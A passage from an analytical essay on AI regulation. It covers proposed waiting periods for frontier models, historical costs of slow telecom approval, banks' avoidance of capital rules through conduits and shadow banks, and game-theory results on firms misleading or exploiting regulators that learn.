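Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a company that trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock ran the AI Futures Project's model on these waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). Larsen and Dean estimated the effect of capping the share of computing power a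 company spends on making models more capable in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay | Until | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
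| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 15 per cent cap from January 2027 | about a year | Rapid self-improvement of AI | Larsen and Dean |

Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. Gould and Bostock say that waiting adds little time because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland's medians come from very wide distributions, and Gould and Bostock use the same forecasting model as Lifland, so their figures are not independent evidence for Lifland's. All of the estimates depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, which METR could measure only with a wide margin of error.

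The mathematician Olle Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs. Outsiders can't rule that out, although Amodei has given a public account, and a false claim would do damage if an employee exposed it.

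One company slowing down also does little for a regulator concerned with the most advanced models, because the fastest developer sets v. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a competitor could soon take the place of one that slowed down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

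### What late approval cost telephone customers

Slower progress also delays any benefits of the technology. The best-known estimates of that loss come from American telephone regulation, where companies needed permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and often from state regulators, before offering a new service.

Jerry Hausman's *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997) treats a missing product as one whose price is so high that nobody buys it. Hausman estimates how demand changes with price to find the *virtual price* at which demand would fall to zero. The gain from a new service is roughly half the difference between the virtual price and the actual price, multiplied by the number of units sold. Customers miss out on that gain for every year that a regulator delays the service.

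Hausman's first case is voice mail. AT&T asked the FCC in 1981 for permission to build it into its local telephone service. The FCC refused, partly because it feared that AT&T would subsidise the new service from ordinary telephone bills. The court judgment that later broke up AT&T barred its former local companies from offering information services. The restrictions ended in 1988, and the companies launched voice mail in 1990, five to seven years later than he thinks they otherwise would have.

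The second case is the mobile telephone. The technology was ready in the early 1970s, but the first American service did not open until late 1983, in Chicago. For most of that time the FCC could not decide whether AT&T, its rivals or both should run the networks. Companies in Scandinavia and Japan started earlier, using equipment that AT&T's laboratories had invented.

| Service | Data | Gain to customers per year | Range of estimates | Loss in one year of delay |
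|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice mail | 18 states, 1991–94 | $1.27 billion | $0.48–2.1 billion | $1.0–1.27 billion (1988) |
| Mobile telephones | 30 largest urban areas, 1989–93 | $49.8 billion | $24–50 billion | $16.7–33.5 billion (1983) |

For mobile telephones, Hausman puts the total loss at close to $100 billion. He notes that the economists Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley had already estimated it at about $85 billion for a ten-year delay. Because the technology was more primitive in 1983, the figures for that year are based on a price 50 per cent above that of 1994, and the lower 1983 figure also halves the demand.

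The size of these gains depends heavily on how demand responds to price. In the simplest version of Hausman's formula, the gain equals customers' spending divided by one less than the *price elasticity*, which is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. Hausman estimated an elasticity of 1.61 for voice mail, with a standard error of 0.52. An elasticity of 1.3 would fit the data almost as well and would double the gain. For mobile telephones he estimated 0.51, and the formula gives no finite answer when the elasticity is below 1. He therefore counted only the gain from the fall in price since 1985, and checked the result against a straight-line demand curve, which gave the lower figures.

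Hausman also chose two services that became very popular. He mentions others that failed, such as AT&T's Picturephone, and customers would have lost almost nothing if those had been delayed. The average loss from delay would be smaller across all the services that companies proposed.

The estimates leave out any benefits of the delay. Gregory Rosston, a former FCC economist commenting on the paper, suggested that the FCC may have withheld permission for voice mail to press AT&T into opening its network to competitors. Hausman replied that consumers were the real pawns. He may be right, but a full account would subtract the value of any competition the FCC won from the estimated losses. Hausman had also testified for the local telephone companies in a separate FCC case on network prices, so readers have some reason to check his assumptions, and he reports enough of them to make that possible.

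James Prieger (2002), in *Regulation, Innovation, and the Introduction of New Telecommunications Services*, counted services instead of valuing them. The FCC regulated new services more lightly for a time, which Prieger used as an experiment. He modelled how often companies created services and how long each waited for approval. During the lighter period, companies created 60 to 99 per cent more services than the model predicted under the stricter rules. Allowing for both creation and approval, he estimated that companies would have introduced 62 per cent more services to customers without the stricter rules.

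An earlier study, *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services* (Prieger, 2001), found larger effects. It reports that when Indiana released a telephone company from rate-of-return regulation, the company created services three times as fast and approval delays nearly disappeared.

Prieger's count of services gives a minor billing option the same weight as the mobile telephone, so his percentages are a poor measure of how much customers lost. The FCC also did not choose its period of lighter regulation at random. Companies may have held services back until it began, or the technology may have improved at the same time, and either would make light regulation look more productive than it was.

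### Whether to delay the rule or the technology

The harm a slow regulator does depends on whether companies need approval before they launch. American telephone companies could not launch a service until the regulator had acted, so delays kept useful products from customers. AI developers can mostly release a model unless a rule forbids it, so delays leave the public exposed to risks the old rule doesn't cover. Amodei's proposals would move AI some way towards the telephone system's approach. Besides the waiting period, he wants the government to be able to block releases, and even internal training, that pose an unacceptable risk.

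Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that regulators should often be slow on purpose. He borrows the idea of a *real option* from finance. The option to invest now or later is valuable to a company because it may learn more before it decides. He thinks a regulator holds the same kind of option and gives up the chance to pass a better law by passing one early. He adds that existing consumer protection and discrimination law already covers much of what AI does.

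Koh and Sanguanmoo apply the same reasoning to the technology and reach nearly the opposite policy. In their view, a developer that scales up early gives up the chance to stop. Their disagreement with Rinehart is largely about whether the law or the technology is harder to undo. If a legislature can repeal a bad AI law more easily than society can withdraw a harmful AI system, developers should wait. Rinehart's case is stronger for laws that nobody will reopen for a decade and for products that a company can recall.

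How much to slow the technology also depends on its benefits, which the regulator's loss in the numerical example does not include. Suppose the progress that raises a also brings users benefits worth b per year for each unit of a. With a charge of 1 fixed for three years, halving the speed of progress lowers the regulator's average loss from 4 to 2.1 and the average value of a from 3.5 to 2.75. Slowing down is worthwhile if b is less than about 2.5.

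Hausman's method can estimate a number like b, but only after customers have been buying the product for several years. Forecasts made earlier can be badly wrong. When the courts broke up AT&T, the company expected the United States to have about 1 million mobile telephone subscribers in 1999. By the end of 1996 there were 42 million.

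## How did banks respond to rules that stayed fixed?

In the drift calculations, the developer responds to a rule only by taking less risk. Banks have often changed the form of their business instead, so that a rule no longer applied to it. The economist Edward Kane used the term *regulatory dialectic* for the cycle in which a government imposes a rule, firms find ways around it, the government writes a new rule, and firms look for ways around that one.

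Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, used the idea to explain how American banking changed in the 1960s and 1970s. He hypothesized that bank managers adapt better, on average, than managers of the agencies that supervise banks. When markets and technology change faster and the future becomes harder to predict, banks respond sooner and agencies respond later, so the gap between their response times widens.

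In *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, Kane (2013) later described the dialectic as a game with no stationary equilibrium. Firms lobby and avoid rules quickly, while agencies usually need a long time to write new ones. By avoidance, Kane means obeying a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, whereas evasion means breaking the rule. Unlike the fast player in two-timescale models, firms in Kane's account never settle on a response for long, because each new rule contains new loopholes.

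### Deposit-rate ceilings and money market funds

Kane's main early example was a cap on the interest American banks could pay. Many people in the 1930s blamed the wave of bank failures on competition for deposits, so a 1933 law banned interest on checking accounts and required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to cap interest on savings. According to Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025), the cap mattered little at first. In 1936 banks could pay up to 2.5 per cent on savings, while the US Treasury paid less than 0.25 per cent on short-term borrowing. In 1955 the cap was still 2.5 per cent and the Treasury paid 1.75. By 1966 the Treasury was paying nearly 5 per cent, and savers could lose a lot of interest by leaving money in a bank.

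The Federal Reserve raised the caps frequently, and one increase in late 1965 caused a crisis. Large banks moved to the new maximum at once and drew money away from savings and loan associations, which financed most of their mortgages with small deposits. Mortgage credit became scarce in 1966. Congress held hearings in June and by September had passed a law that extended the caps to savings and loan associations. The regulators acted quickly in this case, and the trouble arose because Federal Reserve officials had not expected so many banks to move to the new maximum immediately.

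Banks found many ways around the caps. They gave depositors toasters and umbrellas, handled checks for less than it cost them, and moved customers' money automatically between savings and checking accounts. Savings banks invented an interest-bearing account that let customers write something very like a check.

The most successful response came from outside the banks. A *money market fund* pools savers' money to buy the short-term debt of governments, banks and companies, and passes on the interest. According to Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025), the first one opened in 1972. There were 36 funds in 1975, 90 in 1980 and 649 in 1990. Federal Reserve governor Partee (1980) told a Senate subcommittee that the funds held almost $50 billion, nearly five times as much as at the end of 1978, and that the number of accounts had risen from about 500,000 to almost 2 million.

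Congress could have capped what the funds paid. Partee opposed this because it would hurt savers and because fund shares, unlike deposits, carried no insurance and no promised return. He preferred to remove the caps on banks gradually. Congress chose that course in 1980, planning to finish in 1986. In 1982 it let banks offer accounts at market rates straight away. The ban on interest for business checking accounts lasted until 2011.

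The caps that banks avoided in the 1970s created a new industry, and the funds remained after the caps were removed. Regulators were still trying to make them safe fifty years later. In September 2008 the Reserve Primary Fund, which had started the industry in 1972, lost money on debt of the failed investment bank Lehman Brothers. Investors withdrew more than $400 billion from funds that held company debt, and the Federal Reserve had to make emergency loans. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the funds, then allowed them to stop a run by charging fees or blocking withdrawals. When the pandemic began in 2020, investors who feared being locked in withdrew even faster, and in 2023 the SEC largely dropped the fees and blocks.

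### A promise that lasts 364 days

Basel I, a 1988 agreement among bank supervisors from the largest economies, created a different kind of gap. It required banks to hold *capital* worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, with each asset weighted by its supposed risk. Capital is the money from shareholders and similar sources that absorbs a bank's losses. An ordinary company loan counted in full, so a loan of $100 million required $8 million of capital.

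A promise to lend counted for less than a loan. If it ran for more than a year, half of it counted, so a promise to lend $100 million required $4 million of capital. If it ran for a year or less, none of it counted. Banks therefore sold companies 364-day credit lines, renewable each year. A shorter line is less risky because the bank can refuse to renew it if the customer gets into trouble, but a 366-day line is barely riskier than a 364-day one, and it required $4 million more capital for every $100 million promised.

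### Loans that left the books

Banks used short promises on a much larger scale through *conduits*. A conduit is a company that a bank sets up to buy loans and bonds that typically last three to five years. It pays for them by selling *asset-backed commercial paper*, debt that usually falls due within 30 days, and repays the old paper by selling new paper. The main buyers were money market funds, which had grown out of the deposit-rate caps and now financed a way around the capital rules.

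Investors bought the conduit's commercial paper because the bank guaranteed it. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) explains how the type of guarantee determined how much capital supervisors required the bank to hold. Under a *credit guarantee*, the bank had to repay investors whatever happened to the conduit's assets, and supervisors required as much capital as if the assets were on the bank's own books. Under a *liquidity guarantee*, the bank had to repay them only while the assets were not in default. Supervisors thought this covered temporary cash shortages rather than bad loans, so they required no capital.

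In practice the liquidity guarantee covered bad loans as well. Banks wrote the contracts so that an asset was in default only after, for example, a rating agency had downgraded it below investment grade or late payments had passed a set level. Ratings and late payments change slowly, while half of the outstanding paper matured within 28 days. Investors who heard bad news could stop buying and collect their money from the bank long before any asset counted as in default.

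The table shows the capital a bank needed for $100 million of assets that count in full.

| Arrangement | Capital required |
|---|---|
| Assets on the bank's own books | $8 million |
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | $8 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee, US and most of Europe before 2004 | 0 |
| The same, under the US rule of July 2004 | $0.8 million |
| The same, under the standard method of Basel II | $1.6 million |
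| Conduit of a Spanish or Portuguese bank | $8 million |

Basel II, the successor agreement, was coming into force in Europe when the financial crisis began in 2007. American banks were still under Basel I.

American authorities had a chance to close the gap after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and investigators found that it had hidden debt in similar companies. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, ordered banks in January 2003 to put conduits on their balance sheets and issued a clearer version that December. The order exempted conduits whose expected losses someone else had agreed to bear. Because defaults had been rare, expected losses were only around 0.1 per cent of the assets. Banks sold this small part of the risk to outside investors and kept the rest. Bank of America did this with its largest conduit in October 2003. Citibank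 restructured two conduits with some $93 billion of paper and had less than $1 billion of conduit assets left on its balance sheet. The board revised its order within a year, but the same device let banks avoid both versions.

In July 2004 the four federal agencies that supervised banks issued their own rule. It let banks permanently leave conduit assets out of their capital calculations and set the capital charge for liquidity guarantees at a tenth of the full amount. The charge had been zero, but banks had feared a much stricter rule, and the conduit market had stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began. The market doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. The conduit paper that commercial banks backed with liquidity guarantees grew from about $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion.

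### Who bore the losses

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held American mortgage debt. Within a day, the extra interest that buyers of overnight asset-backed paper demanded jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points, and by December outstanding paper had fallen to $833 billion. To find out what happened to investors, Acharya and colleagues collected reports from the rating agency Moody's on almost every conduit in the world and recorded which ones failed to repay.

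The table also lists two weaker guarantees. *Extendible notes* let the conduit postpone repayment, usually by up to 60 days. *Structured investment vehicles* also issued longer-term debt that nobody guaranteed.

| Guarantee | Paper in July 2007 | Share in default by end of 2008 | Estimated loss to sponsors | Estimated loss to investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity | $844 billion | 0% | $42–127 billion | 0 |
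| Credit | $204 billion | 0% | $10–31 billion | 0 |
| Extendible notes | $243 billion | 7.4% | $11–34 billion | $0.9–2.7 billion |
| Structured investment vehicle | $104 billion | 16.6% | $4–13 billion | $0.9–2.6 billion |
| All | $1,396 billion | 2.5% | $68–204 billion | $1.7–5.2 billion |

Sponsors, mostly banks, bore about 97 per cent of the losses. The dollar amounts are rough because few banks reported their losses on conduit assets, so Acharya and colleagues assumed losses of 5 to 15 per cent. State Street, one of the few that did report, lost about 23 per cent. The split between banks and investors is much more certain because it depends on which conduits repaid investors.

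Acharya and colleagues followed 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006 to find out whether capital rules were the motive. Thinly capitalised banks used conduits more. When a bank's equity was lower by 2.6 per cent of its assets, a typical difference between banks, its liquidity-guaranteed paper was higher by about 10 per cent of its equity, against an average of 25 per cent. Paper backed with credit guarantees, which saved no capital, showed no such pattern, which makes it hard to argue that banks simply needed conduits for ordinary business reasons. The fees were also small. Deutsche Bank earned 6 million euros on commitments of 6.3 billion, about 0.1 per cent, while Acharya and colleagues estimate that the capital it avoided would have cost about 0.4 per cent.

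Conduits were only one of these devices, which together changed what the capital ratio measured. In the same sample, total assets rose from 1.8 times risk-weighted assets in 2000 to 2.2 times in 2006. At those ratios, a bank that kept its capital at exactly 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets would have held $4.40 of capital for every $100 of total assets in 2000 and $3.60 in 2006, without breaking any rule. The 10²⁶ threshold weakened in a similar way, except that better algorithms would have weakened it even if no developer had tried to avoid it.

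### Mortgages move to other lenders

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments tightened the rules for banks. Lenders that take no deposits, often called *shadow banks*, stayed outside most of those rules. Their share of new American mortgages rose from about 30 per cent in 2007 to 50 per cent in 2015. Among government-insured mortgages for borrowers with weak credit, their share reached 75 per cent.

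In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2017), Buchak, Matvos and colleagues tried to separate the effect of regulation from that of technology. Some shadow banks, such as Quicken Loans, took applications almost entirely online, and these lenders made about a quarter of shadow banks' mortgages in 2015.

The economists first looked at four burdens that had increased for banks: capital requirements, the treatment of rights to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over earlier mortgages, and a change of supervisor. The change of supervisor affected banks under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was widely considered lax. When it closed, those banks moved to a different agency. Because the burdens affected banks more in some counties than in others, the economists could compare counties before and after each change. Banks lent less in counties where they were more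 exposed, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

They then built a model in which banks, online lenders and other shadow banks compete for borrowers and differ in their regulatory burden, convenience and costs. They fitted it to mortgage rates and market shares. Regulation accounted for about 60 per cent of the roughly 20-percentage-point rise in shadow banks' share, and technology for about 30 per cent. Online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than others and still grew, which suggests that borrowers were paying for convenience.

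The comparison of counties is stronger evidence than the split, which depends on the model. In an earlier draft, Buchak and colleagues estimated the shares at about 55 and 35 per cent. The burden of regulation also includes lawsuits over past conduct, which are not rules that anyone could have revised. Shadow banks relied almost entirely on selling their loans, mostly with guarantees from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and other government-backed bodies. Without those guarantees, stricter rules for banks might have led to fewer mortgages instead of a new set of lenders.

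*Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022) later showed that shadow banks replace banks in mortgages that are easy to sell, but can do little where the lender has to keep the loan. Seru (2019), a co-author, argued in a lecture that anyone judging a new banking rule should analyse its effects on banks and shadow banks together.

That limit makes the mortgage figures a poor guide to *private credit*, loans to companies from investment funds instead of banks. These funds keep their loans and finance them with investors' money, so they do not need a government-backed buyer. Private credit has grown a great deal since regulators raised banks' capital requirements, which fits Kane's account, but the timing alone can't show how much of the growth the rules caused. Investors looking for higher returns when interest rates were low would also have produced growth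 in those years.

### Why new financial rules disappoint

Governments greatly expanded financial regulation after 2008. The rulebook for British banks grew from about 400,000 words in 2007 to more than 720,000 in 2017. In the United States, the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required 243 rulemakings and 67 studies from eleven agencies. In *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short*, Awrey and Judge (2020) ask why experts still disagreed a decade later about whether these rules had made the financial system safer.

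Awrey and Judge's explanation is a mismatch between finance and the procedures for regulating it. Finance changes constantly, partly because firms move business away from whatever the rules make expensive, so regulators never fully understand the system. The procedures are designed as if they did. An agency therefore does extensive study and consultation before it adopts a rule, keeps adding detail to perfect it, and rarely checks afterward whether it works. In terms of the drift formulas, such an agency has a long drafting delay followed by a long revision interval. Awrey and Judge would put more effort into learning after a rule takes effect, and the tools they discuss include stress tests and sunset clauses.

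Awrey and Judge also consider three older explanations. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argues that legislators write bad financial laws because they act in haste after a scandal. Others blame banks' influence over lawmaking, or the fading of public interest as a crisis recedes. Awrey and Judge think each is partly right. But technical bodies, working under much less political pressure than Congress, developed many of the disputed reforms after 2008, and some of the unintended effects threatened banks more than the public. Fading public interest also doesn't explain doubts about reforms that are still in force.

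Banks lost tens of billions of dollars on conduits, but this is a weaker defence against the charge of industry influence than it seems. Banks had wanted the exemption because for years it let them expand without raising capital, and lobbyists can obtain a rule that later harms the firms they work for.

### Slow, lenient or captured?

A slow regulator can leave a gap because it has not yet caught up. A *captured* regulator leaves one because it serves the firms it oversees, and a lenient one because it values cheap credit or thinks the risk is small. The results can look identical. In the numerical example with c = 1, suppose that a has risen from 1 to 2. One regulator set its charge when a was 1 and has not revised it since, so the charge is 0.5 and the developer chooses a risk of 1.5. A second regulator revised its charge yesterday but counts harm at only a third of its true size. It minimises

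½ × ⅓ × (2 − θ)² + ½θ²,

which also gives a charge of 0.5 and a risk of 1.5. An outsider can tell them apart only when they next revise. The first regulator will raise its charge to 1, and the second will leave it where it is.

The American rule of July 2004 was a revision of this kind. By then accountants had been reviewing conduits for almost three years, and Moody's had explained in a 2003 publication that conduits let a bank finance its customers without holding extra capital. The agencies knew about the gap and made most of it permanent. Spanish and Portuguese supervisors faced the same financial technology but required full capital for conduits, and their banks sponsored none. Two countries are a small sample, but they show that a supervisor could prevent this kind of avoidance without being fast, though it needed a rule that treated an asset the same wherever the bank put it.

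This evidence suggests that the agencies were lenient more than slow, but it does not show capture. The assets had high ratings and a good record, and the agencies may honestly have thought that the guarantees carried little risk. Kane's 2013 paper takes the darker view that lobbyists build loopholes into rules and the industry then treats them as entitlements. His example is CDARS, a network whose founders included a former Comptroller of the Currency and a former Federal Reserve governor. It splits a large deposit among many banks so that each piece stays under the federal insurance limit, which let one customer insure up to $50 million. More than 3,000 institutions had joined, and Kane argues that authorities rarely undo an innovation once it is so widely used. The example shows who benefits from a loophole and why it lasts, but not that anyone bought the regulators' consent.

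Politics also explains much of the delay over deposit rates. A presidential commission recommended in the early 1970s that Congress gradually lift the caps. Large banks agreed, but small banks, savings institutions, estate agents, builders and unions generally did not, and the regulators split along the same lines. Kane's *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry* adds that bank regulators might have preferred to restrict money market funds, but the SEC resisted their attempts to gain that power. In 1981 the Federal Reserve's chairman, Paul Volcker, asked Congress to make the funds hold reserves as banks did, but the funds and the SEC persuaded it not to.

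Kane's claim that firms adapt quickly has better support than his claim that agencies cannot. Banks needed nine months to restructure conduits and almost no time to use a higher rate cap, though no one opened a money market fund until 1972. Agencies were often slow by choice or because of a dispute. In the same 1980s chapter, Kane writes that delay does the most damage when a risk is growing fast and has political protection, so he does not treat speed and politics as separate causes. Faster procedures alone will not make a regulator close a gap it left on purpose.

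How long a legislature takes also depends heavily on what it is trying to do. In 1966 Congress extended the rate caps about three months after its hearings, but it needed most of the 1970s to agree on removing them. The EU took far less time to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules than to adopt the Act.

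## What changes when firms anticipate the next revision?

Firms can get around an existing rule, as banks did when they built conduits to avoid a capital rule, but they can also act now to influence a rule that does not exist yet. In two-timescale models where the slow regulator leads, the developer responds only to the current rule, so its response is reliable evidence of what it can do. A developer that expects the regulator to use this evidence may instead choose its response to influence the next rule. In the ratchet effect, for example, a firm hides its ability in order to avoid a tougher target.

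### Misleading a regulator that learns

Yu and Chen (2024) give a small example in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*. A leader tries two actions and learns which one gives it a higher payoff, while a follower sees each choice and responds. The table uses their numbers with illustrative labels. Each cell shows the regulator's payoff and then the developer's.

| Rule | Developer complies smoothly | Developer complies clumsily |
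|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Light | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

Under either rule, the developer earns more in the moment by complying smoothly. If it does, the regulator measures a payoff of 0.3 from the strict rule and 0.2 from the light one, so it keeps the strict rule and the developer earns 0.1 a round. If the developer instead complies clumsily whenever the regulator tries the strict rule, the regulator measures 0.1 from the strict rule and 0.2 from the light one. It then settles on the light rule, and the developer earns 1 a round. The deception lowers the developer's payoff by only 0.05 each time the regulator tries the strict rule.

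A developer can act strategically to shape the next revision only if it knows what the regulator gains from each outcome. Yu and Chen show that a follower (here, the developer) that sees only its own rewards can do no better than give its best response each time. AI developers are probably closer to knowing the regulator's gains as well, because agencies publish their goals and their estimates of costs and benefits.

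### Reacting slowly on purpose

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, show how a leader can protect itself by reacting slowly. The leader learns the follower's payoffs over T rounds. The follower plans ahead but discounts future payoffs by a factor γ per round, so with γ = 0.9 a payoff in the next round counts for nine-tenths of the same payoff today.

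Suppose the leader uses only evidence that is at least D rounds old, which makes D a drafting delay. Whatever the follower does today can then affect the leader's rule only from D rounds later. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything the follower could gain from that point on is worth at most

γ^D/(1 − γ)

today. A follower will not give up more than this amount now to mislead the leader, so its response is always within this distance of its best response. To keep the distance below ε, the leader needs a delay of

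D = (1/(1 − γ)) × log(1/(ε(1 − γ))),

rounded up. The table gives the delay for ε = 0.1.

| Discount factor γ | Delay needed, in rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 47 |
| 0.99 | 691 |

If a round is a year, a regulator facing a firm that discounts the future at about 10 per cent a year would need to wait 47 years between revisions. The number is this large because the formula allows for the worst case, in which fooling the regulator once could win the firm the highest possible payoff for ever. Revising about every ten years was enough in the earlier example, where a capable developer stood to gain modestly by imitating a less capable one.

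The discount factor can also reflect the chance that the follower leaves the game. If a developer sees an even chance each year that its present business, or the present rules, will stop mattering, then γ = 0.5 and a delay of only six years is enough. Fast technology may therefore weaken the motive for misleading regulators. But a six-year delay greatly increases losses when the technology moves. In the drift example, where the developer's preferred risk rises by 1 a year and the regulator revises every three years, the delay raises the average excess loss from 0.75 to 14.25.

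A long revision interval does not give the same protection, since what a firm does in the month before a review can change the rule almost at once. Haghtalab and colleagues avoid this by alternating between two copies of the learning process, so that evidence from each period sets the rule two periods later. This at most doubles the leader's losses from learning.

Haghtalab and colleagues measure those losses by *Stackelberg regret*, the gap between the leader's total payoff and what its best fixed commitment would have earned from a follower that always gave its best response. For a seller who does not know demand, they prove that the regret grows no faster than

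√T + 1/(1 − γ),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Spread over many rounds, the loss per round shrinks to zero, and a more patient buyer adds a one-off cost. Learning is slower for algorithms that judge people, such as the bank's credit scores in Zrnic and colleagues' work. There the regret grows with T^(3/4), so the loss per round falls only as T^(−1/4).

These guarantees assume that the leader commits in advance to a learning method the follower knows, and that only the follower discounts the future. The second assumption is reasonable for a permanent agency facing a start-up that may not survive, but it fits badly when a government looks no further than the next election and a large company plans its data centres ten years ahead.

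### Learning from a developer as patient as the regulator

Economists have long known a case in which a leader gains nothing by learning from an equally patient follower. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* calls this result the *No Learning Theorem*. A seller offers an item to the same buyer in every round. Only the buyer knows its value to them, which the seller considers equally likely to be 8, 35 or 96. The best fixed price is 96, which earns an average of 32 a round. If the seller cut the price after a refusal, a buyer who values the item at 96 would refuse at first and wait for the cut. The theorem shows that no policy of this kind beats the fixed price.

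The result is fragile. Suppose the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61. With the best fixed policy, a random mix of prices that averages 35, the seller earns 23.3 a round. Over two rounds, the seller can instead earn 26.2 a round by starting at 61 and switching to the mix only after a refusal. The buyer with a value of 96 gains 35 from each purchase at 61, or 70 over both rounds. Refusing first and then buying at the mixed price would gain only 61 on average, so this buyer has no reason to pretend to have a lower value.

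The paper proves that learning usually helps in randomly generated games, with a probability that approaches one as the number of possible follower types grows. The leader has to promise to use what it learns only in the last round, so that a follower loses more than it gains by imitating another type. If the leader cannot make that promise, the ratchet effect returns.

In the imitation example, a similar promise helps the regulator, where the charge starts at 0.8 and would rise to 1 for a capable developer. The table shows the regulator's loss over two years, without discounting, when the developer is capable.

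| Regulator's promise | Developer's behaviour in year 1 | Loss in year 1 | Loss in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Imitates the less capable type | 1.60 | 1.04 | 2.64 |
| The charge stays at 0.8 | Responds fully | 1.04 | 1.04 | 2.08 |
| The charge rises to 0.86 at most | Responds fully | 1.04 | 1.02 | 2.06 |

With a limit of 0.86, the capable developer loses 2.63 over the two years by responding fully and 2.64 by imitating, so it is slightly better off being honest. Almost all of the regulator's improvement comes from ruling out a large increase. The regulator gains only 0.02 more by using what it learns, because the capable developer will reveal itself only if the increase that follows is small.

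Firms also have to believe the promise. In *Responding to Promises*, Hebbar and Langbort (2024) study followers who respond to the leader's reputation, a weighted average of its past commitments. These followers are sceptical but do not try to mislead the leader. Suppose developers give equal weight to the regulator's last four rules, and the regulator permanently raises its charge from 0 to 1. In the first period, developers act as though the charge were 0.25 and choose a risk of 1.75. The regulator's loss is 2.03, slightly more than with no charge, and falls to 1 only in the fourth period. A regulator that judged the new rule by its first results would withdraw it and damage its reputation further.

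Hebbar and Langbort prove that a leader can still learn in this setting. If followers remember B rounds, the leader's regret after T rounds grows no faster than √(BT), so quadrupling the memory doubles the bound. Their leader knows what every type of follower wants and is unsure only which type will come next, which makes its task easier than a real regulator's.

### Exploiting a player that learns by rote

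Some players do not plan ahead. They keep a running total of what each option would have earned and usually choose the one with the highest total. Computer scientists call such learners *mean-based*, and many standard algorithms work this way. Companies already use learning algorithms to set prices and bid for advertisements.

Computer scientists usually judge a learner by its *regret*, which is how much more it would have earned by using the best single option throughout. A *no-regret* algorithm has an average regret per round that shrinks to zero. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under mild conditions, an opponent can always get almost its Stackelberg payoff against such an algorithm, because a no-regret learner facing a constant strategy ends up playing a best response to it. The opponent can sometimes get much more against mean-based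 learners.

The table adapts their example to an agency that learns by rote and an industry that understands this when deciding how carefully to behave. The labels are illustrative, and 0.02 stands for a small positive number. Each cell shows the industry's payoff, then the agency's.

| Industry's conduct | No rule | Strict rule | Voluntary code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
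| Risky | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the industry commits to a fixed mix of conduct, it can earn at most 0, because an agency that expects mostly risky conduct imposes the strict rule. If the industry is instead careful for 50 rounds and then risky for 50, the agency's running totals develop as follows.

| After round | No rule | Strict rule | Voluntary code | Agency's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
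| 50 | 1 | −50 | 0 | No rule |
| 52 | −1 | −48 | 0 | Voluntary code |
| 75 | −24 | −25 | 0 | Voluntary code |
| 100 | −49 | 0 | 0 | |

The strict rule would have been the right choice from round 51, but the agency doesn't choose it because the rule had done poorly in the careful years. The industry earns 2 a round for the last 48 rounds, or about 96 in total. The agency ends with −1, while the best single option would have earned 0, so its regret, the usual measure of performance, is only 1.

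*Swap regret* is a stricter measure of how much the player would have gained by replacing every use of one option with another. If the agency had replaced the voluntary code with the strict rule each time, it would have gained 48. An algorithm that keeps swap regret low evaluates each option over the rounds in which it used that option, so it would have moved from the code to the strict rule within a few rounds. Deng and colleagues prove that nobody can earn more than the Stackelberg payoff in the long run against such a learner. The same limit holds against a learner that keeps only ordinary regret low if it has just two options, since its swap regret is then low too.

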